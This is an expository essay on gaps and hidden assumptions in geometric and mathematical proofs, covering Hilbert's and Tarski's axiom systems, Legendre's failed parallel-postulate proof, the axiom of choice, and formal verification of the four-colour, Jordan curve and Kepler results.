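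Hilbert's axiom is actually a little weaker than I.4. It asserts only that the remaining *angles* agree, and in the example they do, since all four are 45 degrees. Hilbert then derives the equality of the third sides:

1. Suppose AB = A′B′, AC = A′C′ and the angles at A and A′ are equal. By the axiom, the angles at B and B′ are equal.
2. Suppose BC and B′C′ are not equal. Mark the point D′ on the line from B′ through C′ for which B′D′ = BC.
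3. Triangles ABC and A′B′D′ agree in two sides and the angle between them, at B and B′. By the axiom, angle BAC equals angle B′A′D′.
4. So angles B′A′C′ and B′A′D′ are equal, although they lie on the same side of A′B′ and have different second sides. The axiom on copying angles allows only one such angle, which is a contradiction.

In the taxicab plane, this derivation fails at step 3. D′ is the point (−3,1), at distance 4 from B′. The angle at A is 90 degrees, but angle B′A′D′ is about 117 degrees, so triangles ABC and A′B′D′ are a counterexample to Hilbert's axiom itself.

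### Geometries without Archimedes' axiom or Desargues' theorem

Hilbert tested other assumptions in the same way. To build a geometry in which Archimedes' axiom is false, he used functions of a variable t as coordinates instead of numbers. One function counts as smaller than another if it is smaller for all sufficiently large t. Each whole number is then smaller than t, so no finite number of segments of length 1, laid end to end, can cover a segment of length t. All the other axioms are still true. Hilbert also rebuilt Euclid's theory of proportion without Archimedes' axiom, so that theory holds in this geometry too.

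Desargues' theorem states that if the corresponding sides of two triangles are parallel, the three lines joining corresponding corners either meet at one point or are parallel. Hilbert proved it in the plane using the congruence axioms, then showed that the plane axioms without side-angle-side are not enough to prove it. He used a model in which a line bends where it passes through a certain ellipse and is ordinary everywhere else. If three ordinary lines cross at a point inside the ellipse, two triangles with parallel corresponding sides can be drawn with their corners on those lines and all their sides missing the ellipse. In the model, the sides are still parallel, but the three joining lines bend inside the ellipse and no longer pass through one point.

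### Do Euclid's circles cross?

Euclid's first gap is that nothing guarantees the circles of I.1 cross, and Hilbert's five groups of axioms do not guarantee in general that circles cross when they should. We can check this in one of Hilbert's own models, a plane whose coordinates are the numbers reachable from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing, and taking √(1 + ω²) for any number ω already reached. Hilbert used this plane to show that the axioms are consistent if the arithmetic of these numbers is consistent.

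The number √2 is permitted, since it equals √(1 + 1²). Consider two circles of radius 1 + √2/2 (about 1.71), centred at (0,0) and (√2,0). In the ordinary plane they cross where x = √2/2 and y = ±√(1 + √2). But √(1 + √2) is not a permitted number. Every permitted root has the form √(1 + ω²), and 1 + ω² stays positive even if one changes the sign of every √2 used to build ω, whereas 1 + √2 becomes negative. So the circles have no point in common in the restricted plane, although all twenty axioms are true there.

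The statement of I.1 does hold in this plane, because an equilateral triangle needs √3, which equals √(1 + (√2)²). Proposition I.22, which constructs a triangle from three given lengths, fails. This plane has no triangle with sides √2, 1 + √2/2 and 1 + √2/2, although any two of these lengths add up to more than the third. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko, drawing on Robin Hartshorne's textbook, likewise report that Euclid's proofs of I.1 and I.22 need an extra axiom about circles.

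In the French translation, Hilbert added an *axiom of completeness*, which states that one cannot add further points, lines or planes to the geometry and still satisfy all the other axioms. The plane just described violates this axiom, because one can enlarge that plane to the plane of all real numbers, where the missing square root exists and the circles cross. Unlike the other axioms, which are about points and lines, this one is about all the possible larger models of those axioms. Beeson and colleagues call it a "strange mixture of logic and model theory". Hilbert conceded that it was not purely geometrical and made no further use of it.

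The missing circle axiom was probably not an oversight. Hilbert's constructions use a straightedge and a device for copying lengths, not a compass, and he works out which constructions these tools allow. His book aimed to define arithmetic with segments and to find out which theorems depend on which axioms. But anyone who took it as a corrected edition of Euclid would still have been missing this axiom.

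### Redundant axioms

Hilbert was wrong that his axioms were independent. He wrote in the book that "none of them can be deduced from the remaining ones", but for the axioms within each group he gave no argument, calling the matter easy and referring readers to a set of lecture notes. In 1902 the American mathematician E. H. Moore proved one of the order axioms from the others. It states that one can label any four points of a line A, B, C and D so that B lies between A and C and between A and D, while C lies between A and D and between B and D. Scott and Fleuriot recount that later editions turned this axiom into a theorem and dropped two other redundant assumptions about order.

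One of these was that there is always a point between two given points A and C. The proof in the later editions is short:

1. Take a point E that is not on the line AC.
2. Extend AE beyond E to a point F, and extend FC beyond C to a point G.
3. The line EG enters triangle AFC through the side AF, at E. By Pasch's axiom it must leave through FC or AC.
4. It meets the line FC at G, which is not between F and C. So it leaves through AC, at a point between A and C.

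A fact about a single line follows from an axiom about triangles, which is surprising and may be why Hilbert missed it. Half of the parallel axiom is also redundant, because the other groups of axioms imply that at least one parallel exists. Hilbert proves this in the same section where he declares all the axioms independent.

The statement that the axioms were independent was a false mathematical claim, although a redundant axiom does not make any theorem false or leave a gap in any proof.

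Shortening the list of axioms introduced new problems. The first edition assumed that every plane contains three points not on one line. Later editions assume only that every plane contains a point. The stronger statement still follows from the axioms, as Scott shows with an argument using six points and three planes. Hilbert's text neither states nor proves it, though the proof that a line divides a plane into two sides depends on it.

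Another revised axiom reads, "There exist at least two points on a line". This could mean that every line has at least two points, or only that some line does. A human reader would hardly notice the ambiguity, but anyone writing the axiom in a formal language has to choose. Scott tested the weaker reading with a model made from the four corners, six edges and four faces of a tetrahedron, plus a seventh line with no points on it. Every axiom of the first group is true in this model under the weaker reading. Since that reading allows such a line, Hilbert presumably meant that every line has at least two points.

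### What the formal proofs had to add

In *Formalizing Hilbert's Grundlagen in Isabelle/Isar*, Meikle and Fleuriot (2003) translated part of the book for the proof assistant Isabelle and compared the result with Hilbert's prose. According to Scott, they suggested that some of Hilbert's proofs contained logical gaps and unstated assumptions. Scott, whom Fleuriot supervised, later formalized the first two groups of axioms in the proof assistant HOL Light, partly to see whether this verdict was fair.

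Pasch's axiom applies only to a line that lies in the plane of the triangle and passes through none of its corners. The short proof above does not check that EG misses the corners A, F and C, because the figure makes it obvious. Meikle's formal proof of this theorem took 40 steps and 27 additional lemmas, mostly about which points lie on which lines.

Pasch's axiom also leaves two possible exits from the triangle, and a proof has to rule one of them out. Hilbert's text uses the axiom eleven times to prove the three theorems that had once been order axioms, but it covers both exits only twice. In the other nine, the reader has to tell from the figure which way the line goes. The false proof that all triangles are isosceles goes wrong by relying on a figure in the same way.

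One such step nearly convinced Scott that Hilbert had made an error. In Moore's proof about four points, as Hilbert presents it, A, B, C and D lie on one line and E does not. G is a point on AE, and H is a point on GD. The last step applies Pasch's axiom to triangle ADG and the line EH, so one has to know that A, E and H are not on one line. Scott could not derive this and even sketched an argument that nobody could. A search program that Scott had written then found a derivation, which replaces one point at a time:

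1. A, B and E are not on one line, because E is off the line AB.
2. G is on AE, so A, B and G are not on one line.
3. D is on AB, so A, D and G are not on one line.
4. H is on DG, so A, G and H are not on one line.
5. E is on AG, so A, E and H are not on one line.

(Each replacement also needs the new point to differ from a certain old one.) Hilbert's step was correct, and the mistake was Scott's.

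Scott's program exhaustively applied nine rules, without any information about what the figure looked like. One rule was that if two sets of points each lie on a line and share two points, then all the points lie on one line. With the program's help, the formal proof of this part of the theorem shrank from about 80 steps to 17, and the formal proofs in general came to match Hilbert's prose almost line for line. Scott concluded that all the deductions checked up to that point were valid and that the missing steps needed no geometric insight.

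This verdict seems right for most of the gaps. Hamami could find no precise sense in which a gap is "routine" to fill, but there is a fairly good one here, since a program with a short fixed list of rules can fill it. Scott is less forgiving about the two exits in Pasch's axiom. Ruling out one exit can take a lot of work, and whether it can be ruled out yet affects which proofs are possible, so it is hard to call this step obvious.

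Archimedes' axiom involves a different kind of omission. It requires that some *number* n of copies of one segment, laid end to end, pass the end of another, but Hilbert had not said what numbers are or where they come from. They cannot come from the first group of axioms alone, because the tetrahedron satisfies that group with only four points. Scott and Fleuriot filled this gap using the first two groups. They fix a triangle and a few auxiliary points, then construct from each point on one side a new point closer to one end of that side. The starting point serves as 0, the next as 1, and so on. The construction never returns to an earlier point, so it produces an infinite sequence without measuring or counting. They verified the proof in HOL Light.

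### A polygon divides the plane

The largest omission in the book is the proof of a theorem that sounds trivial. Every polygon that does not cross itself divides the rest of its plane into two regions, an inside and an outside. A path of straight segments can join any two points in the same region without touching the polygon, but any path of segments from inside to outside must meet it. In the first edition, Hilbert wrote that this followed "without serious difficulty" from the fact that a line divides a plane. That phrase was gone by the ninth edition, and a note listed the change as a correction. The book still had no proof, though a supplement to the later editions cites one published elsewhere.

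The theorem has an easy proof in full Euclidean geometry. The proof fixes a direction that is not parallel to any side, draws a ray in that direction from each point of the plane, and counts how often the ray crosses the polygon. A point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. But Hilbert states the theorem directly after the axioms of connection and order, before he has introduced parallels, distances or angles, so "the same direction" has no meaning yet. The polygon may also wind like a maze, and without Archimedes' axiom, the maze's corridors may be infinitely narrow.

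Oswald Veblen, a student of Moore's, published a two-page proof from similar axioms in his 1903 doctoral thesis. The proof tries to show that a second closed path that crosses the polygon once must cross it again. It does this by following the path through a series of triangles that share one corner of the polygon. Scott found the argument satisfactory on reading it but could not formalize it, because Veblen never says which property of the path carries over from each triangle to the next. Scott is reasonably certain that the proof is invalid, and the mathematician Hans Hahn had already judged it inconclusive.

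Scott then worked out a new proof from Hilbert's first two groups of axioms, and HOL Light verified it. Hilbert was right that the theorem about polygons is true, but he underestimated how much work the proof would take. A reader could have filled in the missing steps about points on lines while reading, but not this proof.

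## What did Tarski's work bring to light?

Hilbert wrote the axioms of geometry in ordinary prose, so a phrase such as "there exist at least two points on a line" could be read in two ways. In a course at the University of Warsaw in 1926–27, Alfred Tarski presented axioms in a language too limited to allow this kind of ambiguity. Tarski and others later found that several of these axioms were unnecessary. Tarski also proved that a program can in principle decide every statement in this language. Similar work on the parallel postulate and on set theory exposed assumptions that good mathematicians had used without noticing.

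### A geometry of points

In Tarski's geometry, variables stand only for points, and there are two basic relations. A–B–C means that B is between A and C, or is the same point as one of them. AB ≡ CD means that A is as far from B as C is from D. Everything else is an abbreviation. For example, "C is on the line through A and B" stands for "A–B–C or B–C–A or C–A–B". This works because a fixed number of points determines each line, circle or triangle, as Tarski explains in *What is Elementary Geometry?* (1959). Beeson and colleagues used a similar language to check Euclid's proofs.

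The axioms reached their final form in a 1983 book by Wolfram Schwabhäuser, Wanda Szmielew and Tarski. Boutry, Kastenbaum and Saintier (2024), in *Towards an Independent Version of Tarski's System of Geometry*, list them for the plane:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symmetry | AB ≡ BA | A segment is as long in one direction as in the other. |
| 2. Transitivity | AB ≡ CD and AB ≡ EF ⇒ CD ≡ EF | Segments equal to the same segment are equal. |
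| 3. Zero length | AB ≡ CC ⇒ A = B | Different points are some distance apart. |
| 4. Construction | There is an E with A–B–E and BE ≡ CD | One can extend AB beyond B by the length CD. |
| 5. Five segments | A ≠ B, A–B–C, A′–B′–C′, and each of AB, BC, AD and BD ≡ the matching segment with primes ⇒ CD ≡ C′D′ | Explained below. |
| 6. Identity | A–B–A ⇒ A = B | Only A is between A and A. |
| 7. Inner Pasch | A–P–C and B–Q–C ⇒ there is an X with P–X–B and Q–X–A | Segments from two corners of a triangle to the opposite sides cross. |
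| 8. Lower dimension | There are A, B, C with none of A–B–C, B–C–A, C–A–B | Some three points are not on one line. |
| 9. Upper dimension | P ≠ Q, AP ≡ AQ, BP ≡ BQ, CP ≡ CQ ⇒ A–B–C or B–C–A or C–A–B | All points equally far from P and Q are on one line. |
| 10. Parallels | A–D–T, B–D–C, A ≠ D ⇒ there are X, Y with A–B–X, A–C–Y, X–T–Y | If T is beyond BC inside the angle at A, some line through T meets both sides. |
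| 11. Continuity | Explained below | There are no holes in a line. |

Axiom 5 replaces side-angle-side without mentioning angles. The three sides of triangle ABD determine the angle at B, and so the angle between BD and the extension BC. The lengths BC and BD then determine CD.

Axiom 11 rules out holes like those in the rational plane, where Euclid's circles fail to cross. Under this axiom, if every point of one collection comes before every point of another on a ray from A, then some point separates the two collections. Since Tarski's language has no variables for collections, the elementary version of the theory replaces this axiom with an infinite list, one axiom for each pair of collections that formulas in the language can describe. Tarski proved that no finite list of axioms could replace the whole system.

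### Axioms that turned out to be theorems

Tarski's original system had twenty axioms, according to Tarski and Givant (1999). By 1959 there were twelve, plus continuity. In connection with a course at Berkeley in 1956–57, Tarski, Eva Kallin and Scott Taylor had shown that several axioms were superfluous by deriving them from the others. The final list has ten axioms, plus continuity.

One of the dropped axioms stated that if A–B–C, then C–B–A. It seems too basic to prove, but a short proof from the final list works:

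1. By axiom 4, there is a point E with B–C–E and CE ≡ CC. By axiom 3, E is C, so B–C–C.
2. Apply axiom 7 to A–B–C and B–C–C, with B in the role of P and C in the role of Q. There is a point X with B–X–B and C–X–A.
3. By axiom 6, X is B. So C–B–A.

Another dropped axiom was that if A–B–D and B–C–D, then A–B–C. Applying axiom 7 to these hypotheses again gives a point X with B–X–B and C–X–A. The first means that X = B, so C–B–A and therefore A–B–C.

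Both proofs apply Pasch's axiom to a "triangle" that may be flat. Beeson and colleagues note that Tarski deliberately allowed the points in A–B–C to coincide because this made other axioms unnecessary. They avoided such cases in their own system because they can "express unintended things". A shorter list of axioms is therefore not always easier to understand, and a reader could easily miss that axiom 7 implies facts about a single line.

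*Connectivity* was harder to prove. It states that if A–B–C and A–B–D, with A and B different, then A–C–D or A–D–C, so a line cannot fork beyond B. Tarski still treated it as an axiom in 1959, and Haragauri Gupta proved it from the other axioms in a 1965 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Beeson says the proof has an "elaborate counterfactual diagram" and decided to keep an axiom of this kind because Gupta's argument is not in the spirit of Euclid. Several Greek manuscripts of Euclid include a closely related axiom, that two lines cannot enclose a space.

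Gupta also proved that every segment has a midpoint without using circles, continuity or the parallel axiom, whereas Euclid relies on I.1. The easiest case, which Beeson and colleagues used in repairing Book I, is a segment AB that is already the base of an isosceles triangle, with CA equal to CB:

1. Extend CA to E and CB to D, so that AE equals BD.
2. By Pasch's axiom, AD and BE cross at a point F.
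3. By Pasch's axiom again, applied to C–A–E and B–F–E, the segments AB and CF cross at a point M.
4. C and F are each equally far from A and B, so every point on the line CF is too. Hence M is the midpoint of AB.

This is the figure that Proclus used to bisect an angle, with the missing crossing points supplied. Other segments take more work.

According to *Herbrand's theorem and non-Euclidean geometry* (2014), Gupta also showed that inner Pasch and outer Pasch, Peano's two versions of Pasch's axiom, each imply the other, given the rest of Tarski's 1959 axioms.

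Nobody has shown that the final list has no redundant axioms, but Gupta found a modified list that has none. It restores the axiom that A–B–D and B–C–D imply A–B–C, makes axiom 6 a theorem and rewords three others. In *A further simplification of Tarski's axioms of geometry* (2013), Makarios showed that slightly changing one axiom makes another unnecessary. Boutry and colleagues prefer axioms that each express one limited property, even if this makes the list longer. They split Pasch's axiom into a version for genuine triangles and the statement that A–B–C implies C–B–A. They use Rocq to check the models that show the axioms are independent, because a small change in an axiom's wording can change whether it holds in a model.

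### Deciding statements by eliminating quantifiers

Tarski's main result was a method for deciding whether any given statement in this language is true. The method first uses coordinates to turn AB ≡ CD into an equation between sums of squares and A–B–C into an equation and two inequalities. A statement about points becomes a statement about numbers, built from polynomial equations and inequalities with the *quantifiers* "for all" and "there is". *Quantifier elimination* then replaces this statement with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers.

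For example, take the line–circle axiom, that a line with a point inside a circle meets the circle. For the circle x² + y² = 1 and a non-vertical line y = mx + k, it reads:

For all m and k, if there is an x with x² + (mx + k)² < 1, then there is an x with x² + (mx + k)² = 1.

To eliminate x, move the 1 to the left and collect terms, which gives (1 + m²)x² + 2kmx + k² − 1. As x varies, the lowest value of this expression is (k² − 1 − m²)/(1 + m²), and it takes every larger value as well. So it is negative for some x exactly when k² < 1 + m², and zero for some x exactly when k² ≤ 1 + m². The axiom becomes:

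For all m and k, if k² < 1 + m², then k² ≤ 1 + m².

This is true for all m and k, so the whole statement reduces to "true". The elimination relies on square roots, so it would fail for rational numbers. The line y = x satisfies the inequality, since 0 ≤ 2, but it would have to meet the circle where x² = 1/2, and no rational number has that square.

Tarski's method works for polynomials of any degree and any number of quantifiers. It needs only that non-negative numbers have square roots and that polynomials of odd degree have zeros. Any number system with these properties (a *real closed field*) satisfies the same statements as the real numbers. Tarski showed that the models of the axioms are exactly the planes with coordinates in such a system. A statement that is true in the ordinary plane is therefore true in every model, so the axioms prove it. This makes the theory *complete*, meaning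 the axioms prove or refute every statement in the language. It is also *decidable*, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether the axioms prove or refute a given statement.

If a proof in this language skips a step, the missing claim either follows from the full list of axioms or contradicts them, and a program could find out which. The claim cannot be independent of the full list in the way that the parallel postulate is independent of the three axioms in the first section. For gaps of this kind, Hamami's "routinely" could mean "by running the procedure".

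The procedure can be impractically slow, and the language cannot express many ordinary theorems. Tarski points out that these include statements about polygons with arbitrarily many corners, such as Hilbert's theorem that a polygon has an inside and an outside. Adding variables for finite sets of points would allow such statements, but the theory would then be undecidable, because it could express arithmetic.

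Whether a step leaves a gap also depends on which axioms the author had. Tarski's full list implies that every angle can be divided into three equal angles, but this no longer follows if the line–circle axiom, which is roughly what ruler and compass allow, replaces continuity. Tarski conjectured in 1959 that no mechanical method can decide which statements follow from these weaker axioms, and Martin Ziegler proved it in 1982. So a program can decide whether a step in elementary geometry is true, but no program can decide in every case whether it follows from axioms like Euclid's.

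Tarski proved that if a statement uses "for all" but never "there exists", and it follows from the full list of axioms, then it also follows from the axioms without continuity. So only statements that something exists can depend on continuity. This fits Euclid's first gap, which concerned the existence of a crossing point.

### The assumption in Legendre's proof

The best-known case of a hidden assumption in geometry is the parallel postulate. For centuries, mathematicians tried to prove it from Euclid's other axioms. Georg Simon Klügel surveyed about thirty attempts in a 1763 dissertation. By Beeson's count, Adrien-Marie Legendre published three different mistaken proofs, and he still believed in them in 1833, a year after János Bolyai published an account of a geometry in which the postulate is false.

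Boutry (2018), in *On the Formalization of Foundations of Geometry*, examines one of these proofs. It concerns the *defect* of a triangle, the amount by which its angles fall short of 180 degrees. Giovanni Saccheri had already shown that the defect is never negative, and Legendre tries to show that it is never positive:

1. Suppose that triangle ABC has a positive defect d and an acute angle at A.
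2. Extend the line from A through the midpoint of BC by its own length, to D. Triangle DCB is congruent to ABC, so its defect is also d.
3. Draw a line through D that meets both sides of the angle at A, at B₁ beyond B and at C₁ beyond C.
4. Triangle AB₁C₁ consists of ABC, DCB and two other triangles. Defects add up when one joins triangles together, so its defect is at least 2d.
5. Repeating this n times gives a triangle with a defect of at least 2ⁿd, which eventually exceeds 180 degrees. This is impossible, so d is 0.

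Boutry finds that the argument tacitly uses Archimedes' axiom several times, most visibly in step 5. But the parallel postulate does not follow even with that axiom added, because step 3 assumes without justification that some line through D meets both sides of the angle.

In a geometry like Bolyai's, a point inside an angle need not lie on any segment joining the two sides. In one model, the points are those inside a circle of radius 1, the lines are its chords, and a special formula for distance makes the axioms other than the parallel postulate true. Let A be the centre of the circle and the vertex of an angle whose sides point 30 degrees above and below the horizontal axis. Both sides reach the rim at x = √3/2, about 0.87, so any segment joining them stays to the left of that value. The point (0.9, 0) is inside the angle, but no such segment passes through it.

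In this model, step 3 may work several times if the first triangle is small, but it must eventually fail because the defect can never exceed 180 degrees.

Legendre's assumption is easy to accept because it is true in the Euclidean plane, where the postulate holds. Tarski's axiom 10 is a more precise version of the assumption, and he chose this form because it needs no definition of "angle" or "parallel". Legendre had in effect assumed what the proof was supposed to establish. Other failed proofs made similar assumptions, but according to *Parallel postulates and decidability of intersection of lines*, they were not pointless, because once the assumption is stated openly, such a proof can show that the assumption is equivalent to the postulate.

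### Thirty-four versions of the parallel postulate

In that paper, Boutry, Charly Gries, Julien Narboux and Pascal Schreck used Rocq to sort out these equivalences. They took 34 versions of the postulate and proved that all are equivalent if one assumes Archimedes' axiom and the axioms of plane geometry without parallels. Without Archimedes' axiom, 33 of the versions fall into four groups:

- *Tarski's axiom 10* (nine versions). These include Euclid's own postulate and the statement that a line that crosses one of two parallels also crosses the other.
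- *Playfair's postulate* (nine versions), that there is only one parallel to a line through a given point.
- *The triangle postulate* (eleven versions), that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Another version is that a rectangle exists.
- *Bachmann's axiom* (four versions), that if one draws a perpendicular to each side of a right angle, the two perpendiculars meet.

The remaining version is a form of Legendre's assumption, which requires only that some acute angle has the property used in step 3.

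Rocq's basic logic does not include "P or not P", and the team assumed it only for whether two points are equal. Deriving axiom 10 from Playfair's postulate also requires assuming that two lines either meet or do not, so the two statements are in separate groups. In ordinary mathematics, they are equivalent without Archimedes' axiom.

Playfair's postulate and the triangle postulate are not equivalent without Archimedes' axiom. Max Dehn, a student of Hilbert's, found a model in which the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees but Playfair's postulate is false. One such model starts from Hilbert's geometry without Archimedes' axiom. The coordinates in that geometry are functions of t, and t is larger than every whole number. The model includes only the points whose coordinates, ignoring sign, are less than some whole number. The remaining triangles are unchanged, so their angles still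 add up to 180 degrees. But the lines y = 1 and y = 1 − x/t both pass through (0,1), and neither meets the line y = 0. The second would meet it at x = t, which is too far away to be in the model.

Bachmann's axiom is weaker still, and deriving the triangle postulate from it also needs an extra assumption. Archimedes' axiom is enough in both cases, but weaker assumptions would also work. A textbook that calls these statements "equivalent to the parallel postulate" is therefore right only if it assumes something like Archimedes' axiom.

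A definition can also make a proposition false in a special case. Euclid's Proposition I.30 states that two lines parallel to the same line are parallel to each other. Euclid defines parallel lines as lines that never meet, so no line is parallel to itself, and the proposition is false if the two lines are the same. A reader assumes they are different, but in Rocq the team had to either say so or change the definition. They used a definition in which a line is parallel to itself.

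### The axiom of choice

Analysts also relied on a hidden assumption, the *axiom of choice*. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one element from each. The axiom is needed only when a proof requires choices from infinitely many sets and there is no rule, such as "take the smallest", for making them.

Nineteenth-century analysts made such choices without remarking on them. One example is the proof that a function f is continuous at a point a if f(xₙ) approaches f(a) whenever a sequence xₙ approaches a. Suppose f is not continuous at a. Then there is a positive distance ε such that, for every n, some point within 1/n of a has a value at least ε away from f(a). The next step is to choose such a point xₙ for each n, which means making infinitely many choices without a rule. The resulting sequence approaches a, but the values f(xₙ) do not approach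 f(a), a contradiction.

Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set has a *well-ordering*, an order in which every non-empty subset has a first element. Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue objected, although some of their own results depended on choices of this kind. Mathematicians later used models of set theory to show that the axiom is independent of the other standard axioms.

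In 1924 Tarski proved that the axiom of choice is equivalent to a statement that does not mention choosing, namely that every infinite set has as many elements as it has ordered pairs of elements. For the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, this can be proved without the axiom, because matching the pair (m, n) with 2ᵐ(2n + 1) − 1 uses every number exactly once. Surprisingly, the statement about all infinite sets implies the axiom of choice.

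1. Take a well-ordered set W, with no elements in common with A, that is too large to match one-to-one with any part of A. Such a set exists even without the axiom of choice.
2. Let X be A and W together. By assumption, one can match the pairs of elements of X one-to-one with the elements of X. In particular, each pair (a, w), with a from A and w from W, has its own partner in X.
3. For a fixed a, the partners cannot all be in A, because W would then match a part of A. So some are in W. Take the first w for which this happens, and call the partner f(a).
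4. Different elements a have different partners f(a), so f matches A with a part of W. The order on W then gives a well-ordering of A.

Since every infinite set has a well-ordering, one can choose one element from each set in any collection by well-ordering all their elements together and taking the first element of each set. An author who used the statement about pairs without comment would therefore have assumed the full axiom of choice.

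Today, Lean's `#print axioms` command would list `Classical.choice` for such a proof. That alone does not show that the theorem needs the axiom of choice, just as it does not for "P or not P".

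## What did machine checks of famous modern proofs find?

A determined reader can check any single proof in Euclid or Hilbert by hand, but some modern proofs run to hundreds of pages or rely on calculations that nobody could repeat without a computer. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians have checked several of the most famous with proof assistants. None of the theorems was false, but the checks found mistakes, most of them small. One project also led to the discovery that a notorious supposed mistake had probably never been made.

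### The four-colour theorem

According to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, the four-colour problem dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbours different. The theorem states that four colours are enough for every map in which each country is in one piece. Countries count as neighbours if they share a stretch of border, not just a point.

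Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It starts from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Leave a country X with at most five neighbours blank. The other countries form a smaller map, so four colours are enough for them. If the neighbours of X use only three colours, X can have the fourth. Otherwise some recolouring is necessary. Suppose first that X has four neighbours, which are red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it:

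1. Start at the red neighbour and collect every country that one can reach by passing only through red and green countries.
2. If the green neighbour is not among them, swap red and green in this collection. The red neighbour turns green, and X can be red.
3. If the green neighbour is among them, a chain of red and green countries joins the two neighbours and forms a ring with X. The blue neighbour is on one side of the ring and the yellow neighbour on the other. One can therefore swap blue and yellow in the countries connected to the blue neighbour without touching the yellow one, and X can be blue.

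This argument is correct. Now suppose X has five neighbours, in the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. If no red–green chain joins the red and green neighbours, or no red–yellow chain joins the red and yellow ones, a swap frees red as before. If both chains exist, Kempe made two swaps. The red–green chain separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue–yellow swap turns that blue neighbour yellow. The red–yellow chain separates the second blue neighbour from the green one, so a blue–green swap turns it green. After both swaps, X can be blue.

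Each swap is valid by itself, but the two chains may cross at a red country. The first swap can then turn some yellow countries in the second chain blue. This breaks the chain, and the second blue neighbour may no longer be cut off from the green one. In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. He also used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

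Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan, but instead of the troublesome case of a country with five neighbours, they used a long list of larger arrangements. They had to show that every map contains an arrangement from the list, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample. They analysed about 10,000 cases by hand, and a computer checked around a billion more. Some critics disliked the style of the proof. Others objected, with better reason, that programs often contain errors and that it is hard to connect a program precisely with the theorem it is supposed to prove. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, but it also needed a computer.

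Georges Gonthier answered this objection in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq (now Rocq). It was based on the 1997 version and was about 60,000 lines long. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes this as a shift of trust from special-purpose code to a general logical kernel.

The check found no error that threatened the theorem, but it showed how much the usual arguments rely on pictures. Step 3 above, for example, relies on the reader seeing that a ring has two sides. Gonthier (2008) observes in *The Four Colour Theorem* that people often confuse two notions of planarity, one about curves and one about counting, in arguments that are "pictorially appealing and logically incomplete".

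Gonthier used only the second notion. Each edge of a drawing becomes two *darts*, one for each end. One permutation swaps the two darts of an edge, another goes around the darts at each corner, and a third goes around the darts of each face. A connected drawing is planar exactly when the total number of cycles in the three permutations is the number of darts plus 2. A triangle has 6 darts and 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 cycles, so it is planar. Two loops that cross once on the surface of a doughnut have 4 darts and only 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 cycles, so that drawing is not planar. Gonthier derived a counterpart of "a ring has two sides" from this definition. Casselman's *About the Cover* (2008) uses this work to illustrate how making a proof precise enough for a computer often makes it clearer to people too.

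### Was Jordan's proof wrong?

The *Jordan curve theorem* is the result that every closed curve in the plane that does not cross itself divides the rest of the plane into exactly two regions, an inside and an outside. It is harder to prove than the version for polygons because the curve can be extremely jagged. Camille Jordan published a proof in 1887, but for most of the twentieth century textbooks described it as invalid and credited Oswald Veblen with the first correct proof, in 1905.

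Thomas Hales completed a formal proof of the Jordan curve theorem in HOL Light in January 2005. It has 1,381 lemmas and about 59,000 lines, and it follows an argument based on graph theory that is much later than Jordan's. Hales wanted to mention the error attributed to Jordan in the introduction to his paper, so he read the original proof to find it. In *Jordan’s Proof of the Jordan Curve Theorem*, Hales (2007) reports that he found nothing objectionable. He then wrote to several authors who had criticized the proof, and each admitted to having no direct knowledge of an error.

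The one explicit complaint that Hales could trace was Veblen's, that Jordan assumed the theorem for polygons without proving it. By Hales's analysis, Jordan needs only a weaker fact about the test that counts how often a ray from a point crosses the polygon. The *parity* of the count, meaning whether it is odd or even, does not change if one moves the point slightly. To see this, take the strip between the old ray and the new one. The polygon crosses the strip in separate pieces, each with two ends on the rays, so the two counts add up to an even number. (If a ray hits a corner, one shifts it a little.)

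Jordan then approximates the curve by polygons. If a point is at distance D from one polygon, and a second polygon stays within D of the first all the way round, the point has the same parity for both. Every point off the curve therefore has a definite parity once the approximation is close enough.

Unlike Hilbert, Jordan could use directions and distances from the start, so the parity argument takes only a paragraph. Scott believes Veblen's own proof for polygons is invalid, which makes Veblen a less reliable authority here.

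Hales's defence of Jordan's proof is informal, because the formal proof took a different route. His 2007 article modernizes Jordan's language and fixes minor shortcomings. Michael Reeken, who had co-written a version of the argument in 1996, told Hales that it was "essentially correct" but that Jordan had not presented the details satisfactorily. So the proof had gaps, but apparently ones a reader can fill. Mathematicians had repeated the claim that it was wrong for a century with little checking, as they sometimes do with claims that a proof is right.

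### The Kepler conjecture

Hales cared about formal proof partly because his own proof of the Kepler conjecture had been so hard to check. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent, the density of a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998, with Samuel Ferguson as collaborator. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. According to Fukui, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years, then said they were "99% certain" of it but could not check all the computations. The journal printed the main paper in 2005 with that caveat.

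In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof. The project ended in August 2014. Hales estimates that it took about 20 work-years and that the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long.

The proof reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about small clusters. If a denser packing existed, it would contain a cluster that exceeds a certain bound. Hales described each possible cluster by a graph, used a computer to list all the graphs that could arise, and ruled them out one by one with further calculations. If the list had missed a graph, a possible counterexample would have gone unchecked. Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz checked the list with Isabelle in 2006 and found that it was complete. It also included unnecessary graphs, which took extra time to rule out but did not make the proof wrong, and they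 cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771.

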